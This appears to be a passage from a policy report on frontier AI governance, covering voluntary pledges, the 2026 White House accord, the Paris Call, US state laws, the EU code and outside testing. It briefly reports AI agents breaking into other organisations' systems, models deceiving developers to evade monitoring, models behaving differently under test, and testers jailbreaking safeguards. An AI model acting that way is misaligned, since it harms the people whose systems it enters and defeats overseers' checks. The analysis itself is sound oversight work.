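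*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the 2023 promises into a rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, and the average was just over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Because the rubric counted only public evidence, outsiders could not tell whether a company that scored zero had poor security or excellent security it kept secret, which is a problem for any promise that relies on public disclosure.

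A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model shows how hard it is to prove that a company broke a voluntary promise. Google released an experimental version of the model in March 2025 and published a first, short safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be transparent, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Both sides could defend their position because the Seoul text set no date for publishing test results and let companies withhold commercially sensitive information, and nobody had the authority to decide between them.

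### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had made one of the most demanding promises before the Seoul summit. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it promised to pause training if a model became dangerous enough to need safeguards the company did not yet have. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it adds regular public reports on risk.

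Anthropic's main reason was competition. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if rivals carried on. The company also argued that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no developer could easily meet the highest security requirements on its own.

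To put the competition argument in terms of the compliance condition, suppose (again with invented numbers) that a pause costs a developer $60 million if its rivals pause too, but $200 million if they use the time to take its customers. If breaking the promise would cost it $100 million through damage to its reputation, it will pause with the others but not alone. Pressure from rivals can therefore weaken a promise as well as strengthen it. OpenAI had already reserved the right, in April 2025, to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

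Anthropic's original pledge was valuable because it would apply when stopping would hurt the company. But Anthropic could rewrite it without asking anyone, and the loss of reputation evidently did not deter it. Admitting that it will not pause alone is still more honest than keeping an empty pledge, and if a careful developer drops out, the models at the frontier may come from less careful ones. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot control, although Anthropic set its own thresholds there as well. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking the whole industry to slow down. That request fits the company's reasoning in February, since a general slowdown would hurt Anthropic less than pausing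 alone.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page agreement. News reports called it either the White House Accord on Super Intelligence or the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives these names as the agreement's title and subtitle, and the four commitments reported under each name match.

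Each company promised to:

- run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and that prevent them from hacking other systems;
- empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who makes the same check from outside;
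- give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all this and receiving the reports.

The signatories lead or represent Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a line that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". When a reporter asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said it was "morally" binding.

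The structure resembles the compliance group in Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, but without the state's part in it. No agency approves a company's controls, and nobody has to tell the government when management overrules the internal team. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its evaluator and agree with it on what to examine. The reports go to the board, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish them. The commitments also set no limit on acceptable risk. A company could set up all four layers, find that a model was dangerous and release it without breaking any commitment, as long as the controls worked as the company intended.

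The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees much of this flexibility as an advantage. Companies can adapt their controls as models change, and an outside auditor may find a flaw before it does harm. If something goes wrong, the audit record could help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest mistake. But Cato points out that a new developer that never signed has no duties under the accord, and that smaller companies had no say in rules that may later become the industry standard. It is unclear who would decide whether controls are "robust", or whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. Cato worries that this vagueness leaves the executive branch free to punish companies with little justification.

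### When a broken promise becomes deception

Cato and others think the accord could have legal force through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it could affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A company that advertises a safety promise can therefore break the law by not keeping it, even though it may have been free to make no promise.

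The FTC has used this power against technology companies for decades. Zoom told customers that their video meetings were end-to-end encrypted, although it held keys that would let it access them. In a settlement announced in November 2020, Zoom agreed to run a security programme and let an outside assessor check it. It paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, only for breaking the resulting order. In 2012, Facebook settled charges that it had broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that settlement. So *F* can become very large, but usually only after a company has broken both its original promise and the order that followed.

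Deception law would work best for the accord's promises about simple facts. If a developer told business customers that an independent auditor had checked its coding agent, and no auditor had, the FTC would have a strong case. Its case would be much weaker if the developer had promised "robust" controls and they turned out not to be, because reasonable people can disagree about what the word requires. Materiality is another obstacle, since a customer who wants help with spreadsheets may not choose a model for its protections against bioweapons. Deception law protects people misled by a claim, but the victim of a runaway agent may not be a customer and may never have read the promise. The FTC can pursue unfair practices even when no claim was false, but it must then show substantial harm to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh.

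On 30 September, the day after the signing, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but did not say whether it had found any violation. According to the *New York Post*, the investigation had been under way for months, so it cannot have started as a response to a breach of the accord. The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that it concerns allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. In October the agency sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing materials, and planned to question top executives. The request for both marketing materials and incident records is consistent with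 the FTC comparing the companies' claims with their conduct.

The agency's independence is questionable because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on a White House AI task force that Engadget considers more interested in keeping American industry ahead than in regulation. But states also have consumer-protection laws, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under such laws the day before Engadget reported the subpoenas. A state could therefore still sue a company over a broken promise, even if a friendly agency ignored it. A company can protect itself by promising less, or by openly changing a policy before breaking it, as Anthropic did.

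### The Paris Call, clause by clause

Six weeks after the White House accord, President Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The name comes from the 2018 Paris Call on cyberspace, which states and companies also signed. Early press reports listed six states and ten companies. So did Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day of the meeting with a note that the list was still being updated. The official text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral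 AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). Sakana AI, a Japanese developer on the Canadian list, is missing from the Dutch one without explanation.

The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Google and Meta did not sign either. Only two of the large developers have signed all three main agreements since 2024.

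| Company | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | – |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | – |
| xAI | Signed | Signed | – |
| Nvidia | Joined later | Signed | – |
| Microsoft | Signed | – | Signed |
| Mistral AI | Signed | – | Signed |
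| Cohere | Signed | – | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | – | – |

The Call has three parts. In the first, policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for testing models and managing their risks, especially loss of human control and misuse for cyber attacks or weapons of mass destruction. They also agree to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository. This could remedy the problem Wang and colleagues ran into, since outsiders could compare results instead of relying on whatever each company chose to disclose. But the text sets no date and leaves open who decides which findings are sensitive.

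The second part, on responsibility, opens with the document's strongest sentence, which commits the signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. How much this requires depends on the country, because signatories have no standard to comply with where the authorities have not set or recognised one.

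Developers promise without qualification to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate", and in a way consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives evaluators little access today could cite the last phrase to continue doing so. Developers also promise to have a way to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This excludes copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the text does not specify when a company must use the shutdown mechanism.

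The wording is softer on users removing safeguards, a risk that developers only "acknowledge". This includes abliteration, which means editing a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Developers also recognise the importance of continuous risk management, monitoring and reporting lines that protect their researchers, and are committed to "working on" a clear internal governance structure with independent oversight. The White House accord is more specific on governance because it requires a board committee.

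In the official text, states only "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including when the harm crosses borders. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) overstated this by reporting that policymakers had committed to clarifying liability. The states' firmest promise, in the third part, on sharing information, is to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels. All the signatories also commit to information sharing and early warning, but they only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of quickly telling one another about serious ones. They will explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

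### Whether the Paris Call is a useful first step

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call is too weak. It contains no sanctions and no shared limits on risk, so two developers could get the same alarming test result and one could release its model while the other withheld it, without either breaking the Call. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text, but that voluntary standards had failed before and would fail again unless regulators followed them up. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only weeks earlier, in September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. The Paris text also needed the companies' signatures,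 which may be why its testing clause is so heavily qualified.

In Seoul, companies had already made more specific promises about dangerous models, although the French presidency presented the Call as the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. The Paris text is new in that both governments and developers have signed it and both have duties under it, so each side can cite it if the other falls short. It is also more concrete than the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III presented to AI executives on 4 December 2026 and which, according to The National, were not designed to shape regulation.

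The best argument for such first steps is that the companies' frameworks, though late and mostly weak, later influenced binding law. That influence is not guaranteed, since the executive order that followed the White House commitments of 2023 lasted less than 15 months.

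## Laws that enforce rules the developers help to write

California began requiring frontier safety frameworks by law in January 2026. New York's law takes effect a year later, and the governor of Illinois signed one in July 2026. The EU reached a similar result through a code of practice that developers helped to draft. These arrangements share a basic design, in which the law names the dangers and requires each large developer to have a framework for managing them. The company writes the framework, and the state can punish the company for not having one or not following it.

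CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) compared nine such texts, including six state bills, the EU code and the Seoul commitments. Under all nine, developers are to write a framework, disclose at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. Bills that required much more failed. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and would have let the attorney general seek damages for catastrophic harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The next year its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53, which mostly turned the leading companies' existing practice into law.

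The result resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that none of the three state laws expressly lets an official send weak rules back to the company.

### Who the state laws cover

The three laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" has trained or started to train such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

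The frameworks must address catastrophic risk. The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyber attack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. New York uses the same definition, and Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* sets the same thresholds for deaths and damage.

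Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the fines in the California and New York laws apply only to large developers.

The computing threshold may also miss dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. Models like it gain much of their ability from the time they spend working on each question, which a training threshold does not measure. Counting the operations is also difficult, because a company might or might not include failed training runs or the computing power it used to generate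 artificial training data. A company could also design a model to stay just under the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models, using a test such as annual spending on research. The state laws partly do this with their revenue test. However, a large frontier developer's framework has to cover only its frontier models, so it can leave out a smaller model with dangerous abilities. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but it cannot change them itself.

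### What companies must publish and report

A framework under SB 53 must cover ten topics, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects model weights and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The company must review the framework every year. It can change the framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company could therefore drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did with its own policy, if it explained why.

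The law is firmer about timing. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new frontier model. Such a duty would have largely settled the argument over Google's late safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the duty does not apply when a company shares a model mainly for others to evaluate, and a company might claim this exception for a release it called experimental.

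Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This gives officials some view of systems they could not otherwise know about. California lets a developer choose a different schedule if it is reasonable, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the regulator to agree to the change.

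Large developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Unlike the FTC's deception rule, this ban applies even to statements that are unlikely to mislead customers, but a company has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. California protects employees in risk-related jobs who report dangers or violations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) notes that New York left whistleblower protections out of its final law.

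The duty to report a "critical safety incident" covers less than the term suggests. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only on the scale defined above. The only other reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 may not meet any of these conditions, even though the models entered other organisations' systems.

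| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
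| Who receives the incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The Illinois reporting rules in the table come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before the final vote. The penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the split between 2027 and 2028 comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

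### Who enforces the state laws

In California, only the attorney general can sue for penalties. Latham & Watkins say the same of Illinois's law, but McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, said the state's emergency agency would also have a role in enforcing it.

New York comes closest to having a specialised regulator. Large developers must give the new office a statement that names their owners and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Operating without a current statement costs $1,000 a day. The office can also make rules to carry out the act, and may consider requiring companies to report or publish more. The attorney general handles the larger penalties.

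Amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two other business groups opposed it unless amended. New York cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Both states also dropped mandatory outside audits during negotiations, CSIS found, though Illinois later adopted them.

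Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws create a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine see a de facto one, since the leading developers operate in all three states and are unlikely to run a separate safety programme for each. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The laws require nearly identical contents in the frameworks, which supports the first view, but they differ on reporting deadlines and audits, which supports the second. The laws could be short-lived. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration has asked Congress to override them.

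### How the EU wrote its code

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe, and stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk, and the Commission can designate others. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice.

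The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who led the 2023 white paper on frontier regulation. About a thousand participants, including AI companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the developers privileged access. The companies influenced the text but did not control it, unlike the platforms that wrote the EU's first disinformation code.

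The code changed in ways that the larger developers could welcome. The first draft listed six systemic risks that every developer of the most capable models would have to assess. The final version, published in July 2025, lists four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Large-scale discrimination moved to a set of other risks for developers to consider, and automated AI research was no longer a separate item. The number of safety commitments also fell, from 16 in the third draft to ten, but this is a weaker sign of how strong the code is, because the experts merged some commitments.

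The code still requires more than the state laws do. A company that signs its safety chapter must define levels of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, estimate when its models will reach levels they have not yet reached, and explain why it considers a given level acceptable. It may release a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable with a safety margin. It must send the AI Office its full framework and a report on each model. A first report on a serious incident is due within two days if the model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

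The public has a weaker right to information in the EU than in California. A company has to publish only summaries of its framework and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outsiders in Europe therefore depend more on the regulator, which sees more information than its American counterparts.

### Who signed, and what signing gains them

About two dozen companies had signed the code by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, not the ones on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

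Meta must comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the code. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they meet their legal duties, while Meta has to show this by other means. The Commission has warned companies that do not sign to expect more requests for information. It must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. The Commission promised that, during the code's first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

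The content codes under the Digital Services Act play a similar role, but the AI Act also allowed the Commission to impose common rules of its own if the code was not ready by August 2025 or if the AI Office found it inadequate. Companies therefore had a reason to help finish a text they could accept.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing to hand over information. These powers give the Commission the intermediate sanctions that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

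As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have fined any developer under these powers, but it is too early to judge it on that. Before it fines a company, it must share its preliminary findings and give the company a chance to reply. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act came more than two years after the largest platforms became subject to that law.

### What size of fine deters

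The compliance condition shows how much the European and Californian penalties differ. For example, a developer with a worldwide turnover of $40 billion could (hypothetically) save $50 million by skipping tests its framework requires. We assume that the developer cares only about expected costs, that a regulator who catches it imposes the maximum penalty once, and that it loses nothing else if caught, so *L* is zero.

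The largest possible European fine is 3 percent of $40 billion, or $1.2 billion. The company will run the tests if

**p ≥ $50 million ÷ $1,200 million ≈ 4.2 percent**

so a chance of detection of about one in 24 is enough. In California, one violation costs at most $1 million, which gives

**p ≥ $50 million ÷ $1 million = 50**

and no probability can be higher than 1. Even if the company were certain to be caught, it would come out $49 million ahead by skipping the tests. The fine would equal about 13 minutes of its turnover.

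California's attorney general would have to prove at least 50 separate violations to close the gap. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so skipping one round of testing might count as a single violation or as one for each missing test. In New York, where the maximum penalty rises after the first violation, 18 violations would be enough.

The European result depends heavily on assuming the maximum fine. The Commission has to weigh how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, so it may impose less. With a fine of $120 million, a tenth of the maximum, the necessary chance of detection would rise to 42 percent. That would be hard to reach for breaches inside a company, where the regulator may learn of a skipped test only from an employee.

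Reputation changes the Californian result more than the fine does. If the developer expected to lose $50 million in business by skipping the tests, it would run them even without a fine. A lawsuit could create that expectation, because a court can decide whether the company broke its framework. Nobody had that authority over the Seoul promises. But the law's effect would then depend on customers caring about the violation, and many may not.

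Access to the market matters more in Europe, where regulators can order a model off the market, than under SB 53, which gives the attorney general no such power. Suppose the developer earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU and a quarter of this is profit. A month off the European market would cost it about $167 million in profit, so a 30 percent chance of such an order would be enough to make it run the tests, even without a fine.

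### Rules that are easy to keep

The example treated the $50 million cost of compliance as fixed, but under these laws a company has a lot of control over that cost because it writes the rule. If it does not want to run a test, it can leave the test out of its framework. Penalties can make a company follow its framework, but they do not improve the framework. They could make it worse, because a larger fine makes a strict promise more expensive to break and so makes leaving out tests more tempting.

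A vague rule is also easy to comply with. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. Braithwaite wanted company-written rules to solve this same problem with "true and fair" accounts, but they solve it only if they are specific, and he relied on an agency to insist on that.

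The state laws list ten topics that a company's framework must cover, so a framework that left out internal use, for example, would not comply. But SB 53 requires a company to describe only how it "approaches" each topic, and a few general sentences might be enough. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which gives a court a slightly clearer standard to apply. No state law sets the level of risk at which a company must stop. The EU code is more demanding because it specifies four risks and requires measurable risk levels, although the company still proposes the level at which it must stop.

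Publication also helps, because people can compare one company's rules with another's. A developer whose threshold for bioweapons is much looser than its rivals' may have to explain why to journalists, customers or its own staff. Regulators can also use the comparison to see what is feasible. But comparison does little when all the frameworks are weak, as Stelling and colleagues found them to be in 2025. Companies can also redact trade secrets and security details, which outsiders may need to compare the tests.

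A regulator with the power to judge whether a framework is adequate would address the weakness more directly. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so the Commission can find that a company has broken the Act even if it fully followed its own framework. California's attorney general can act if a framework is missing or misleading, or if the company has ignored it, but has no clear power to act if the framework is weak. New York's office might go further by using its power to make rules, but the examples in the New York act concern reporting and publication, and a developer could challenge a rule that set limits on risk.

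*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would give this power to the federal government. Companies would still write their frameworks, but a regulator would set and regularly update minimum standards for them. Unlike the state laws, the proposal separates checking whether a company follows its framework from deciding whether the framework is good enough. Approved private bodies could eventually help with the first task, but only the government could do the second. The minimum standards would never fall below the level of safety already reached, so a company could not weaken its promises when competition increased.

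If a careful developer's new safeguards can become next year's minimum for everyone, it may hesitate to publish them, or it may publish them partly to burden its rivals. Early standards are also likely to contain mistakes. The TSA had to loosen its pipeline rules within about a year, and a regulator that had promised never to lower its safety level would find such corrections harder to defend. ARI would allow technical requirements to relax as long as safety did not suffer, but regulators and companies would probably disagree about whether a given change reduced safety.

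There is also a case for waiting to set limits. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier regulation should, at least for now, mainly help the public and the government understand the risks, because experts disagree about which dangers will appear and how to measure them. Publication and incident reports are useful for that even if nobody can reject a bad framework. An official who set a limit too early might also have to rely on the companies' advice about where it should be. This argument supports SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence, but not treating a published framework as proof of safety. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in the state Senate in February 2026, came close to treating it that way. The bill would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it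 had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also have met the publication condition by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements.

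## Outside auditors and evaluators

A safety framework describes what a developer intends to do. Outsiders can check what it did by testing its models, auditing whether it follows its own procedures, or investigating an incident. Each method requires different access and provides different information. For example, a company may pass an audit by following every step of a weak procedure, and a model that passed its tests may still cause an accident.

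### Testing, auditing and investigating

Evaluators give a model tasks or hostile prompts and record what it does. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that researchers can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, but cannot reproduce the largest AI models in their own laboratories. Anyone with an account can test a released model through its public interface, but testing it before release or without its safeguards requires the developer's cooperation. Testing without safeguards shows evaluators what a thief could do with stolen weights. Developers do much of this work themselves and also bring in outside groups, such as the non-profits METR and Apollo Research. In 2023 Anthropic hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to study whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon.

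A test result shows how a particular version of a model responded to particular questions. For example, Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard that requires developers to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. If a tester used exactly 500 questions from the first set, the model could answer 25 of them and still pass.

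An auditor who checks procedures may not need access to the model, but does need internal test records, security logs, minutes of release decisions and interviews with staff. Certification firms already do a less demanding version of this audit under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. The standard requires a company to set its own AI policy and objectives, assess impacts and keep records. Hadfield and Clark note that it leaves the technical detail to the company. A certificate is therefore evidence that a company has a management process, but not that its models are safe.

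Investigators need the most access because they have to reconstruct an event. They need the exact model version, complete logs, and people who will explain what they saw, before anyone deletes or overwrites the evidence. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records, and courts cannot admit its accident reports as evidence in damages suits, which gives airlines less reason to resist. Frontier AI has no equivalent. The developer usually investigates itself and decides whether to let anyone else in, as OpenAI did with METR after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A good investigation can uncover a cause that no tester thought of, but one incident is weak evidence of how often the same thing would happen again.

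### What tests cannot establish

A model may fail to do something dangerous in a test because the tester prompted it poorly. Better prompts, more computing time or extra software tools can bring out abilities that the first attempt missed. Tests therefore establish only a minimum level of ability, not the maximum that a regulator wants to know.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out. If a model misbehaves in a share *q* of its uses, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this at 5 percent gives a handy rule: after *n* tests without a failure, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident only that

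**q < 3 ÷ n**

A model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as one in 1,000. If it handles ten million similar requests a day, it could fail up to 10,000 times daily. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use, but attackers deliberately look for whatever the tests left out.

Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how a model behaves in real use. Test results also go out of date. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that developers already adjust their models' weights almost weekly, so a yearly test would cover a product that customers no longer use.

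No test can settle how much risk is acceptable, either. Hadfield and Clark recall that in 1836 a private body, the Franklin Institute, drew up safety standards for steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats. People agreed that boilers shouldn't explode, so that goal didn't need a vote. They disagree, however, about how much help with biology a model should give students if the same help is useful to a terrorist, and a tester has no better claim to decide that than anyone else.

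### The government's testers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models for their governments. Both began in 2023 as "AI Safety Institutes" and were renamed in 2025. UK AISI is part of the government's technology department, and CAISI is part of NIST, the agency that wrote the cybersecurity framework. Neither started with a legal right to access models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that gave CAISI, then still under its original name, access to major models before and after release. Hadfield and Clark note that neither country has made its evaluations compulsory. The European Commission, by contrast, can require developers to let it test their models.

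Voluntary access has still produced useful results. In July 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers more than 30 models. The institute's testers found ways round the safeguards of every system they examined, though doing so was taking longer. Getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took them about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

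The institutes differ greatly in size. UK AISI reports funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, while Congress gave its American counterpart about $10 million for 2024. Both can test open-weight models more easily because they can download a copy without asking. In September 2025, CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that the most secure of them complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models. The finding may well be right, but CAISI also has instructions to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, so other countries have some reason to want a second opinion.

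A government tester that needs a developer's consent is in a weak position when a test finds a problem. The developer can fix the problem, as OpenAI did, or it can dispute the result and be slower to share its next model. But because the institute is publicly funded, it doesn't have to keep the developer as a paying client.

### A market in private regulators

Hadfield and Clark want private firms to do most of the regulating. The government would set the outcomes it wants, either as numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as principles. It would license several private regulators that could show they achieve those outcomes. Every company in the sector would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, but could choose which one and switch between them. The private regulator would write requirements, monitor its clients and, with the government's authorisation,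 fine them.

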